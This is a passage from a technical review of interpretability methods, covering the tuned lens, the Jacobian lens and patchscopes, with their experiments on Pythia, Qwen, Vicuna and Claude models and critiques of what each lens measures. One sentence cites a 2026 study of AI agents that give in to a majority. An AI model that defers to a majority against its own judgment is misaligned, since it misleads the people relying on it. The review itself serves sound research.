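They then erased each direction from the model's activations, let the remaining layers run, and measured the change in the final output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model.

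A direction could still affect the lens and the model differently, for example by raising the probability of "dog" in the lens and lowering it in the model. The second test, stimulus–response alignment, checks for this. Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at a layer of Pythia 160M and replaced the activation's components along them with those from another randomly chosen text. They then compared the resulting change in the lens's distribution (the stimulus) with the change in the model's final distribution (the response), using cosine similarity between the changes in log probability, with more weight on likely tokens. The two changes agreed more in later layers, and the tuned lens agreed with the model somewhat better than the logit lens did at every layer.

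Both tests give good reason to think the tuned lens relies on information the model uses. But they compare the lens with the rest of the network, so a lens that did all of the remaining computation itself would get a perfect score.

### Whether the tuned lens skips ahead to the answer

In the toy example, the middle activation favors Rome, and only the later layers shift it toward Paris. The tuned lens still gives Paris 88% at the middle layer, because b_l supplies what those layers will add. This correctly predicts what the model will output from this activation, but it is misleading as a measure of what the model has computed by that layer.

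In a real model, the matrix can cause a subtler version of this. Suppose an activation contains a direction for France, and a later layer looks up the capital and writes a direction for Paris. The matrix can learn to map the France direction onto the Paris direction, because doing so lowers the training loss. The lens would then show "Paris" at a layer where the model had represented only "France". Training on the model's output rather than on correct answers doesn't prevent this, because the shortcut helps predict that output.

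For this reason, Curth and colleagues kept the raw logit lens in their 2026 study of family-relation problems. They wanted to know how close each layer was to a state from which the answer could be read directly, rather than what that state would become after further processing. The raw lens suits that question, but when it first shows an answer at a late layer, the model may have just computed the answer or may have held it for some time in another format. The raw lens alone is therefore not enough to tell why Qwen2.5 models become readable later than Phi-4.

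Billa tested how well each lens identifies the best layer for steering Gemma-2-2B towards a given answer. For five types of question, Billa added a steering vector at each of the 26 layers, measured how much it raised the answer's probability, and compared the best layer with the one where each lens was most accurate. For four of the five types, steering at the raw lens's most accurate layer achieved at least 99.7% of the best possible effect, while steering at the tuned lens's achieved 88%, 47%, 8% and −2%. Billa attributes this to the fact that a steering vector affects the model's output through W_U and the normalization, with no learned correction in between, and the raw lens measures that same uncorrected effect.

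The exception was geography, where the tuned lens picked the best layer and the raw lens picked the last layer, which achieved 0.1% of the best effect. This one failure of the raw lens may be an artifact. The lens should reproduce the model's output at the last layer, so their accuracies should match, but Billa reports 28% for the raw lens and 60% for the model on the same prompts. Billa attributes similar last-layer anomalies in other models to a normalization mismatch, but a mistake such as normalizing twice could also produce them.

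In Billa's experiments, the tuned lens showed answers two to five layers earlier than the logit lens, and at layer 22 it raised accuracy on geography from 26% to 70%. Billa considers it the better tool for finding when a concept first emerges, but that conclusion needs further evidence, because a lens that predicts what later layers will compute would also show answers earlier.

### What frequent tokens in early layers mean

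Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used tuned lenses to argue that models make statistical guesses in their first layers and refine them in later ones. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the lens's top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia over 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the output. Around 80% of these early top tokens had changed by the final layer.

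The lens could produce this pattern by itself. If it can extract no information about the next token from an activation, it minimizes the KL loss by outputting the average of the model's output distributions, which frequent tokens dominate. The constant b_l could supply much of that average regardless of the activation.

Gupta and colleagues tested for such a bias and found that, at each layer, the lens gives frequent tokens about the same total probability as the final layer does. They also trained lenses in which the most frequent token received 1,000 times fewer updates, and it was still the top token overwhelmingly often in early layers. They conclude that the pattern reflects what the early layers contain. The second test is fair evidence against an effect of token frequency during lens training. The first is less informative, because a lens that had fallen back on the average distribution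 would produce the same result. On either account, early activations hold little information about the next token. These tests don't establish that the model itself makes a "guess" in those layers.

Their evidence for the middle layers is stronger because it includes an intervention. They copied the activation at the answer position from a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", into a run on a multiple-choice question. When they copied it in early layers, Pythia-6.9B still answered with one of the letters A to D, but beyond a certain depth it answered "positive" or "negative". The tuned lens showed the change at nearly the same depth, measured as the first layer where the valid options filled the top ranks. Since the copying did not involve the lens, the agreement suggests the lens was tracking a real change in the activations.

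In an appendix, Belrose and colleagues show that the tuned lens can make even random vectors look more meaningful. They decoded vectors from the weights of a small Pythia model and scored how similar in meaning each vector's top tokens were. For the rows of the MLP output matrices, the score rose from 0.080 with the logit lens to 0.163 with the tuned lens. For randomly shuffled matrices, it rose about as much, from 0.069 to 0.153. Most of the gain therefore came from the lens, so a coherent list of tokens is weak evidence that a vector is meaningful unless we compare it with the lists random vectors produce.

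### How much the tuned lens recovers

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, compared the raw lens with a learned one on a 12-layer model built so that its internal units are easier to interpret. In the middle layers, decoding accuracy was about 5–8% with the raw lens and 30–36% with the learned one. With the raw lens, 38.7% of MLP units wrote something that decoded to a recognizable category of tokens, and the share rose to 65.3% when either lens could supply the category. Counting either lens can only raise the share, but the increase was large in some middle layers, including one that went from 15% to 73%.

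About 35% of the units remained unreadable with both lenses. Oskin's explanation is that units in the same layer write in different formats, so the lens can't correct them all by undoing a single rotation. A map fitted to the whole layer helps most units but can make some that were already readable unreadable. In the last layer, only about 10% of units were readable. A format mismatch can't explain this, because the learned map there is close to the identity. Units in this layer make small adjustments across many tokens.

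For example, the model completes "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". The raw lens shows the relevant words only from layer 9. With the tuned lens, an MLP output at layer 3 already promotes "worst" and one at layer 5 decodes to "opposite". Oskin interprets this as the model computing an antonym before choosing the word. But the comparison is uneven, because the raw readings all come from the final position, while many of the tuned ones come from whichever earlier position looked most relevant. The tuned lens could also be producing "worst" at layer 3 by predicting the final output before the model has computed it.

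If tuned readings were nothing more than previews of the answer, a whole series of them should contain little that the answer doesn't. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, provide a way to check. They showed three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked whether a particular object was present. For every layer they recorded the tuned lens's logits for "yes" and "no", a series of 66 to 82 numbers which they call a trajectory. They then trained linear probes to predict other facts about the picture. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

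| What the probe reads | Color of the object asked about | Size of that object | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation, best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens trajectory | 62% | 81% | 1.13 |
| As many of the top final logits | 85% | 81% | 1.27 |
| Final "yes" and "no" logits | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Chance | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |

The trajectory contains far more information than the final "yes" and "no" logits, including information about objects the question never mentions, so the tuned lens does more than repeat the eventual answer. But it loses much of what the full activation holds, and the top final logits carry about as much information as the trajectory and are much easier to obtain. Looking at the top tokens also doesn't reveal the extra information, because extracting it from small variations in the two logits takes a trained probe. Fedzechkina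 and colleagues did not test raw-lens trajectories, so their results don't show whether the trained map preserves more or less information than plain decoding.

For some purposes the choice of lens hardly matters. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when open models can be used to explain closed ones, repeated its layer-by-layer analysis with tuned lenses on 100 held-out prompts and found no sign that this significantly changed its results. The paper describes the check as exploratory because it covered few layers and a single training run.

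Other corrections avoid fitting a map to the model's output distribution. The Jacobian lens multiplies the activation by its average linearized effect on the final layer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) uses this lens to study AI agents that give in to a majority. A patchscope that has the model repeat the encoded token can also predict the output from middle layers better than the logit lens or the tuned lens.

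## The Jacobian lens: decoding an activation by its average effect on later output

The tuned lens can show an answer too early because its training rewards it for matching the model's output. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also multiplies the activation by a matrix before decoding it, but this matrix isn't trained to predict anything. It measures how small changes to an activation change what the model computes later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method and tested it on Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

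### From one Jacobian to an average

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. The later layers of a transformer take in a vector and return a vector. The entry in row i and column j of their Jacobian gives the rate at which output number i changes when we nudge input number j. Multiplying the Jacobian by a small change δ to the input gives the approximate change in the output:

f(h + δ) ≈ f(h) + J δ

This works only for small changes, because the slopes differ from one input to another.

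The activation at layer l and position t affects the final activation at its own position and, through attention, at every later position t′. Each pair of positions has its own Jacobian, and it changes with the prompt. The J-lens uses the average of them all:

J_l = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t ]

The average runs over positions t, over positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens that resemble pretraining text. It gives one d × d matrix per layer, and the reading is

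lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

If J_l is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues take "final" to mean the output of the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

In the toy model, the later layers add (1.5, 0) to any activation. A small change to the middle activation passes through them unchanged, so the Jacobian is the identity and the J-lens gives Rome 72%, like the logit lens. In the rotated version of the toy, the Jacobian is the rotation that turns the activation back. The J-lens therefore turns (−1.0, 0.5) into (0.5, 1.0) and gives Rome 72% again, while the logit lens gave "blue" 37%. Unlike the tuned lens, which gave Paris 88%, the J-lens adds no constant, so here it only corrects the format. In a real model, what the later layers add depends on the activation,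 so J_l also includes some of their computation.

The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt also reflects the task in that prompt. For example, Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Strengthening the idea of a spider in a middle layer should mainly make "8" more likely here, but would favor other words in other texts. Gurnee and colleagues average over many contexts to isolate what these effects share, a general tendency to say "spider". A J-lens reading is thus a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later, and it may not include the next word.

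### The comparison with the other two lenses

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts: multi-step factual questions, multilingual questions, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming poetry, word associations and typos. Each prompt requires an intermediate concept that is in neither the text nor the predicted output. They applied each lens at one position chosen in advance, and counted the concept as recovered at k if it was among the top k tokens at any layer. They then combined the results over a range of k into a score, which is 1 for a lens that always ranks the concept first.

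The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on the factual questions and the associations, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on the associations and the poetry. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position is a period or a line break, so a lens that favors the next token reveals little.

In one factual prompt, the unspoken step is "Mars" and the answer is "red". With layers numbered from 0 to 100 by depth, the tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onwards. The J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. Gurnee and colleagues chose this prompt to illustrate how the other lenses fail, so the scores are better evidence than the example. Both support the suspicion that the tuned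 lens skips ahead to the answer, although its output still includes "Mars" at lower ranks in some layers.

A lens could also decode the right concept even if its direction for that concept isn't the one the model uses. An experiment tested for this by erasing each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the activations and measuring the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after. On the multi-step questions, erasing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as erasing either of the other two lenses' directions.

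The ranking reverses when we compare how well the lenses predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, and the J-lens is worse than even the plain logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage. That is reasonable if the aim is to find unspoken steps, but it means the perplexity scores that favored the tuned lens in 2023 didn't measure how well a lens finds them. Gurnee and colleagues also say that the logit lens captures much of the same content as the J-lens in practice, though less reliably in earlier layers.

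In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, removing the tuned lens's constant b_l made its readings almost identical to the logit lens's, so its advantage there came from a vector that is the same for every input. This is what we would expect if the frequent tokens that tuned lenses show as early "guesses" come from the lens, although Gupta and colleagues studied other models.

### Which layers give meaningful readings

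In Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readings are mostly noise until about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, they tend to be concepts related to the task, and in the last few layers they switch to the next token. Several statistics also change near layer 38. For example, the scores concentrate on a few tokens, and the top token starts to stay the same across neighboring positions.

All of those statistics come from the lens, so we can't use them to determine whether the early layers lack such concepts or the lens fails to read them. In an experiment that didn't use the lens, Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and switched abruptly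 to the other at a threshold. So something in the model does change at that depth, but the early layers could still hold concepts in a form the J-lens can't read.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, put at least part of the failure down to the lens. Let y be the average of the final activations from position t onwards. The best linear prediction of y from h, in the sense of least squared error, has the slope

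W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)^(−1)

They treat y as a function of h and show that the average Jacobian exactly equals W* if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution. The proof integrates by parts, which turns an average of slopes into an average of y multiplied by the gradient of the log density of h. For a Gaussian, that gradient is linear in h, so the average becomes a covariance. In a real model, the later layers are not linear and the activations are not Gaussian. In the open model Qwen3-8B, both departures shrink as the layer gets closer to the output, which would explain why the lens does badly in early layers.

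Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. A second problem is that later output also depends on activations at other positions, which are correlated with h, so a regression would attribute some of their influence to h, while a Jacobian would not. The least-squares account is therefore best used as a rough guide to where to expect the lens to fail.

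### Swapping one concept for another

Each row of W_U J_l is a direction in the residual stream that belongs to one token, its J-lens vector. The lens scores a token by the dot product of this vector with the activation, up to normalization. The same vectors can also be used to change the activation. To replace "spider" with "ant", Gurnee and colleagues put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V and compute

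c = V⁺ h
h_new = h + V (swap(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the two coefficients in c, one for each vector, that come closest to reproducing the activation. The second line swaps the coefficients and leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors unchanged.

In the toy model, the J-lens vectors are the rows of W_U, which are (2, 0) for Paris and (0, 2) for Rome. The middle activation (0.5, 1.0) has coefficients of 0.25 on the Paris vector and 0.5 on the Rome vector. Swapping the coefficients gives (1.0, 0.5). The later layers turn this into (2.5, 0.5), and the probability of Paris rises from 88% to 98%.

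After the swap from "spider" to "ant" at every position, Sonnet 4.5 says that the animal that spins webs has 6 legs. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-step factual prompts, each time replacing the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The answer that fits the new concept became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

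The vector for "spider" might contain a bit of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To test this, the intermediate concepts and the answers themselves were swapped separately, over different ranges of layers. Swapping the concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier. If it worked only through a trace of the answer, the two swaps should take effect at the same depth, so this is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate concept to reach its answer.

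A concept can also be readable without the model using it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight short passages and replaced the J-lens vector for each passage's language with that of another, such as Spanish with French. When asked to name the language, or a famous author who wrote in it, the model nearly always gave an answer that fit the new language. When asked to continue the Spanish passage, it still continued in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared about equally often in the readings for both kinds of task, so the readings alone would not have revealed this difference. From results like these, they claim more broadly that J-lens directions act as a "global workspace", by analogy with a theory of conscious access in the human brain.

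### Concepts that no single token names

The J-lens has one vector per vocabulary token, so it can only name concepts that are single tokens. "Photosynthesis" shows up as "phot", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that the reader has to put together. The reading is also an unordered list. If it contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", it doesn't show how they are related. Even in the middle layers, some readings make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a single-token name or real content they don't recognize.

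A "template lens" was proposed for longer words. Claude writes passages for which a given word is the natural next word, and the lens averages the activations just before that word and compares this average with those for other words. On 126 multi-step questions, the J-lens was much worse at finding intermediate concepts when they took several tokens, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. But like the tuned lens, the template lens fits a linear predictor of the model's output, and it sometimes gives the final answer instead of the intermediate concept.

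### What the averaging keeps

An average of matrices can behave unlike any of them. Suppose that in half of all contexts the later layers pass on only the first number of an activation, and in the other half only the second. The average Jacobian passes on both at half strength, which the model never does. Ostrow and colleagues looked for such effects in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B, computing 768 Jacobians for each model on texts that included code, poems, recipes and Wikipedia articles in six languages. The singular values of the average matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its main directions, differed markedly from those of the individual Jacobians. So the J-lens does not, in general, describe what the model does with an activation in a particular prompt.

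Their theory gives an exact account of which directions survive. Take a direction v of length one, and let K be the Jacobian for one context and one distance between positions. Three quantities determine how strongly the lens responds to v:

- The magnitude a(v) is the average size of the effect K v, over all contexts and distances. It is large if a nudge along v grows through the layers or persists over many positions.
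- The lag coherence ρ_τ(v) lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the effect points the same way at every later position, and falls towards 0 if the effects at different positions cancel.
- The context coherence ρ_c(v) also lies between 0 and 1, and measures in the same way whether the effects agree across contexts.

The length of J_l v is the product of the three:

‖J_l v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Suppose a nudge along one direction always has an effect of size 1, pointing the same way. Along another direction, the effect has size 3 but points one way in 60% of contexts and the opposite way in 40%. The second direction has a context coherence of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the lens responds to it with strength 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, less than to the first, even though its effect in any single context is three times as large. The lens therefore responds more strongly to steady information, such as a document's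 topic, than to information that changes from word to word or whose effect depends on the context. When a concept is missing from a J-lens reading, the model may still be using it in one of those ways.

A token's J-lens vector is a weighted sum of the directions whose effects on the final activation don't cancel out when averaged. A direction has more weight if its average effect is large and if that effect aligns with the token's row of W_U.

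A corollary of the theory is that a direction selected by the averaging may account for almost none of the variance in activations across texts, or almost all of it. The proof is an example with two directions. A nudge along the first always has the same effect, while the effect of a nudge along the second changes sign between contexts and between positions, so only the first direction's effect remains after averaging. This doesn't determine how much the activations vary along either direction. If their variance is 0.01 along the first and 1 along the second, the first explains about 1% of the total variance, and if the two variances are swapped, it explains about 99%.

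Gurnee and colleagues found that small combinations of J-lens vectors, typically about 25 at a time, never explain more than 10% of the variance of Sonnet 4.5's activations. The corollary is consistent with this result but doesn't predict it. A small share of variance doesn't necessarily mean a small effect on the output. In a test on 90 two-step prompts, they obtained a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept. They split each direction into a part made of J-lens vectors, which held roughly 10–15% of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-lens part redirected the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the rest.

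The formula for ‖J_l v‖ follows from the definitions, so it holds for any model. Ostrow and colleagues have tested whether it predicts which concepts the lens will show, but only on artificial tasks. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by three hidden states that the tokens reveal only part of the time. When the states differed in how long they persisted, the lens's main directions matched them in the predicted order in every training run. When the states differed in how fast they rotated (rotation lowers lag coherence), the order was right in all but one run at one of the two layers. The results for context coherence were noisier. They also use the theory to explain findings on Claude, such as why a concept the model has been told to concentrate on appears in the readings while the model copies an unrelated sentence, but they fitted these explanations to results that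 were already known.

### Replication on open models

Gurnee and colleagues published their code, and the website Neuronpedia hosts J-lens readings for open models. Yan and colleagues ran the most direct independent test. They built a J-lens for Qwen3-8B from 200 Wikitext examples and ran it on the same six kinds of task. An intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens at an average of 18.7 combinations of layer and position per prompt, ranging from 4.7 for associations to 40.1 for multilingual prompts. So the lens also recovers intermediate steps that don't appear in the output in a model from another developer. But they did not run the logit lens or the tuned lens on the same prompts, so the evidence that the J-lens outperforms them still comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

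Yan and colleagues also found that a few pairs of positions dominate the average. The largest Jacobians connect a position to itself or its close neighbors, or involve a few special positions that affect many others or are affected by many others. Using only the largest 20% of Jacobians raised the average count from 18.7 to 22.1, though the count for multi-step questions fell slightly. Using only the largest 1% lowered the average count to 16.5. The researchers describe the work as still in progress.

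## Patchscopes: moving an activation into another prompt and letting the model describe it

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens all turn an activation into a ranked list of single tokens, but no single token is the right answer if the activation represents Diana, Princess of Wales. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) have the language model describe the activation in its own words instead. They copy the activation into a run on a different prompt, designed to draw out a particular kind of information, and read what the model writes next. The model does the translation because an affine map like the tuned lens's may be too simple to translate activations into language, as Barez and colleagues point out.

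### One run, step by step

Every patchscope combines a source run with a target run. Four things specify the source activation: a prompt S, a token position i, a model M and a layer ℓ. Five things specify what happens to it: a target prompt T, a position i* in that prompt, a mapping f, a target model M* and a target layer ℓ*. During the target run, the experimenter makes one replacement:

h*(i*, ℓ*) ← f(h(i, ℓ))

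Here h(i, ℓ) is the source activation and h*(i*, ℓ*) is the activation it replaces. The layers after ℓ* then compute from the new value. In most of the experiments the two models are the same and f is the identity, so the activation goes in unchanged.

The simplest target prompt is the token identity prompt, "tok1 → tok1; tok2 → tok2; ?", where tok1 and tok2 are random tokens. Suppose the source prompt is "The capital of France is", and we want to decode the activation at "is" after layer 15 of a 40-layer model. We run the source prompt and store that activation. Then we run a target prompt such as "seven → seven; blue → blue; ?" through layer 15 and overwrite the activation at "?" with the stored one. Layers 16 to 40 process it together with the rest of the target prompt, and the unembedding matrix turns the result into a next-token distribution.

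Without the replacement, an arrow should follow the "?" to continue the pattern. If the model's top prediction is "Paris" instead, the stored activation must have supplied what the model needed to produce it, because the target prompt doesn't mention France. After the move, the activation can't receive any more information from the source prompt, but the target run's layers can still add information. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the information can be decoded from the activation with the help of those layers.

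If we patch the toy model's middle activation into another prompt at the same layer and let the later layers run, the model gives Paris a probability of 88%, whereas the logit lens gave Rome 72%. In a real model, the result also depends on the information those layers take from the target prompt.

A patchscope replaces an activation in the same way as ordinary activation patching, but its prompts serve a different purpose. In an activation patching example from *PatchLens*, an activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer to "The Colosseum is in the city of" from Rome to Paris. The two prompts are nearly identical, and the experimenter knows both answers. In a patchscope, the target prompt is unrelated to the source text, and the experimenter may not know the answer in advance.

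### Earlier methods as special cases

Ghandeharioun and colleagues show that several older methods fit the same scheme, with different choices for the target:

| Method | Target prompt | Mapping f | Target layer | What the experimenter reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Any | Identity | Last | Next-token distribution |
| Tuned lens | Any | Trained affine map | Last | Next-token distribution |
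| Causal tracing | Source prompt with noise added | Identity | Same as source | Whether the original answer returns |
| Token identity patchscope | Repeated random tokens | Identity | Same as source | Next-token distribution |
| Entity description patchscope | List of names with descriptions | Identity | Same as source | A written description |

The Jacobian lens, which came later, also fits, with the average Jacobian as the mapping.

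Patchscopes unifies the lenses with other methods only in notation, because the lenses insert the activation after the last layer, where no layer is left to combine it with the target prompt or interpret it. Causal tracing does run the later layers. It adds noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer gives the right answer, and then restores one original activation at a time. This measures where in the network an already known answer depends on the subject, but it doesn't produce a description of the activation. The scheme also covers methods that replace activations with zeros (f = 0), although nothing from the source activation reaches the target run in that case.

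Ghandeharioun and colleagues value the notation because it shows which combinations nobody had tried, and don't count it as a contribution in itself. Most earlier work had used the same model and the same prompt for both runs.

### Predicting the next token from a middle layer

The first experiment used the token identity prompt on 2,000 samples from the Pile, a large public collection of text. It covered LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B, all released between 2021 and 2023. Ghandeharioun and colleagues measured how often the model's top prediction in the target run matched its top prediction in the source run.

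From layer 10 upwards, the patchscope beat both the logit lens and a tuned lens on all four models. The largest reported improvement, up to 98%, was in layers 18 to 22. Below layer 10, all the methods did badly, with the patchscope about level with the logit lens and the tuned lens slightly ahead. The choice of tokens in the prompt matters little, since five other random token identity prompts gave similar results on LLaMA2, particularly in the upper layers. The repetition pattern does help, since a target prompt made of padding and a single token worked less well.

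The tuned lens in this comparison is weaker than the one Belrose and colleagues trained. Its A_l and b_l are fitted by linear regression on only 10,000 examples, to reproduce the final activation instead of the final distribution. GPT-J's activations have 4,096 numbers, so there are fewer than three examples per coefficient. The original training used about 65 million tokens, and a lens trained that way might have narrowed the gap. The patchscope also has an advantage because it runs all the remaining layers.

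*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) used the token identity patchscope to check its logit-lens readings. It warns that predicting the next token is not quite the same goal as finding the intermediate results of a computation. The Jacobian lens experiments support this, since the lens that predicted the next token best was the worst at finding intermediate results that the model did not output.

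### Extracting facts about a subject

The target prompt can also ask for a specific fact. To test whether the activation at "States" in "United States" contains enough information to name the country's largest city, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the target prompt "The largest city in x" and replaced the activation at "x". They ran this test on GPT-J for 12 types of fact, with subjects taken from Wikipedia sentences, and counted an answer as correct if it appeared within 20 generated tokens. For comparison, they trained a linear probe at each layer to pick the answer.

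The patchscope was significantly better on six of the 12 tasks and significantly worse on one. These are the average accuracies over source layers for those seven:

| Fact | Probe | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|
| CEO of a company | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Country a food comes from | 5.1% | 63.8% |
| Task done with a tool | 10.1% | 48.1% |
| Currency of a country | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Outside color of a fruit | 35.5% | 71.0% |
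| Phase of a substance | 73.8% | 91.9% |
| General category of an object | 65.6% | 54.8% |

The patchscope has the practical advantage of needing no training, but the comparison also favored it in other ways. A probe can only choose among answers it saw in training, and half the tasks had fewer than 40 examples. Most companies have different CEOs, so the probe's 5.0% accuracy on the company CEO task probably reflects a shortage of examples more than missing information in the activations. The probe scored exactly 0% on seven further tasks in an appendix. The patchscope also got credit if it produced the answer at any target layer, while the probe had only one guess. The significance test overstates the certainty because it treats accuracies at different layers as independent, although neighboring layers hold similar activations.

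The patchscope consistently beat the probe in early layers, and nearly all the cases where it did worse were in late layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that late activations have shifted towards predicting the next token, which makes facts about the subject harder for the model to use. Success rates also depended on the target layer and were highest when the source and target layers were both early to middle ones.

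The activation at "States" has to identify the country only well enough for the target run to look up the city, so a correct answer doesn't mean that the name "New York City" is already in the activation. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) found that an activation for a purple broccoli could still yield the answer "green", which raises a serious question about how much of an answer comes from the activation and how much from the model that decodes it.

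### How a name takes shape in the first layers

The entity description patchscope is used to find the layer at which the activation of the last token in a multi-token name comes to represent the whole name. Ranked lists of tokens can hardly show this. The target prompt lists three names with short descriptions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", and ends in "x". The activation being studied replaces the one at "x", and the model then writes a description for it.

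Ghandeharioun and colleagues used "Diana, Princess of Wales" as the source prompt and took the last token's activation from successive layers of Vicuna 13B. At layers 1 to 3, the model described a country, first in the United kingdom and then in Europe. At layer 4 it described a title held by queens, and at layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. At layer 6 it named Diana, gave her dates and mentioned her marriage. The model seems to add the words of the name to the activation from right to left, starting with "Wales" and ending with "Diana".

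The logit lens at the same position would list words that might follow "Wales". Many of the same words can follow whether the text is about the country, the title or Diana, so the list may not distinguish between them, but a description does. The description also works unusually early in the network, at layer 6 of Vicuna 13B, which is about 15% of the way through. The Jacobian lens's readings on Sonnet 4.5, a different model, were mostly noise until about 38%. The token identity patchscope has no advantage at layer 6, so the gain depends on asking about the current word or name, whose identity early layers hold, and not the next token, which they don't hold yet.

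In Pythia 12B, the last token of "Alexander the Great" produced descriptions of Great Britain at layer 1, the Great Depression or Wall Street at layers 2 to 4, and Alexander himself at layer 5. A probe would probably have missed the Great Depression, because its labels are chosen in advance and few people would think to include it.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the test with the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities in PopQA, a question dataset, and measured the word overlap between Vicuna's descriptions and Wikipedia's short descriptions. The overlap increased over the first five layers and then slowly declined. It was much lower for the least popular entities throughout.

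The decline may have more to do with the method than with Vicuna. "Paris Hilton" yielded a type of pasta at layer 1, the hotel chain at layers 2 to 4 and the socialite at layers 5 and 6, but at layer 7 the model wrote "Placeholder for a variable or concept". If we replace the activation at "x" only at layer 7, the original activations for "x" remain in layers 1 to 6. Each new token in the description can attend to them, and they carry the information that the text contains a literal "x". Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. It doesn't arise when we read only the first predicted token from the patched position, as with the token identity prompt.

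### Patching into a larger model

A small model may be bad at describing its own activations, so Ghandeharioun and colleagues also patched activations from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B. The two models' activations have different formats, so they fitted an affine map between the models' layers. Vicuna 13B's descriptions generally matched Wikipedia better than Vicuna 7B's descriptions of its own activations, for both popular and obscure entities. In the Pythia family, the 6.9B model already wrote better descriptions than the 12B model, and patching into the larger model helped less.

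They also tried next-token prediction across models. Depending on the pair of layers, the larger model's top token matched the smaller model's prediction up to about 70% of the time for Vicuna and 80% for Pythia. Inserting the activation at an early layer of the larger model worked best, presumably because that left more layers to process it.

These results cover only pairs of models from the same family, and a fitted map between less similar models can give misleading results. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) patched activations between models trained separately on different languages. It took an activation from a prompt about one country's capital, inserted it into another model's run on a prompt about a different country, and measured the change in the probability of the first country's capital. An affine map changed this probability, but the paper attributes the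 change to a uniform shift in the output rather than the transfer of a particular capital. It therefore reports results for an orthogonal map, which can rotate or reflect an activation but can't change its length or add a constant.

### Two-step questions

The last of the original experiments uses a patchscope to change the model's answer to a question it would otherwise get wrong. Vicuna 13B may correctly identify Microsoft as the creator of Visual Basic Script and Satya Nadella as Microsoft's CEO, but still fail on "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran "the company that created Visual Basic Script" separately, took the activation at its last token and inserted it at the last token of "The current CEO of". If that activation represents Microsoft, the model only has to name Microsoft's CEO.

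From 1,104 two-step questions, they kept the 46 for which Vicuna answered both steps correctly when asked separately. The patchscope answered 50% of these correctly (23 questions), compared with 19.57% (9 questions) for the model unaided and 35.71% when the prompt began with "Let's think step by step." The last figure can't be a share of 46, since 16 correct answers would give 34.8% and 17 would give 37.0%. It fits 5 of 14, 10 of 28 or 15 of 42, so the step-by-step method may have been scored on fewer questions, but the paper doesn't explain the figure.

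The comparison was also uneven. The patchscope was counted as correct if any combination of source and target layer worked, and Vicuna 13B's 40 layers give 1,600 combinations. Step-by-step prompting got one attempt of 20 tokens, which leaves little room to write out steps. The sample was narrow, since 33 of the 46 questions started from a food and its country of origin. Ghandeharioun and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and acknowledge using their knowledge of how the questions were built. *Auto-Patching* (2025) tries to avoid splitting each question by hand.

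Most successful patches had target layers between about 6 and 16, and patching worked more often when the target layer was no later than the source layer. One explanation for Vicuna's failure without patching is that it computes "Microsoft" only after the layers that would look up the CEO have run. Moving the activation to an earlier layer would let those layers use it.

### Future Lens and SelfIE

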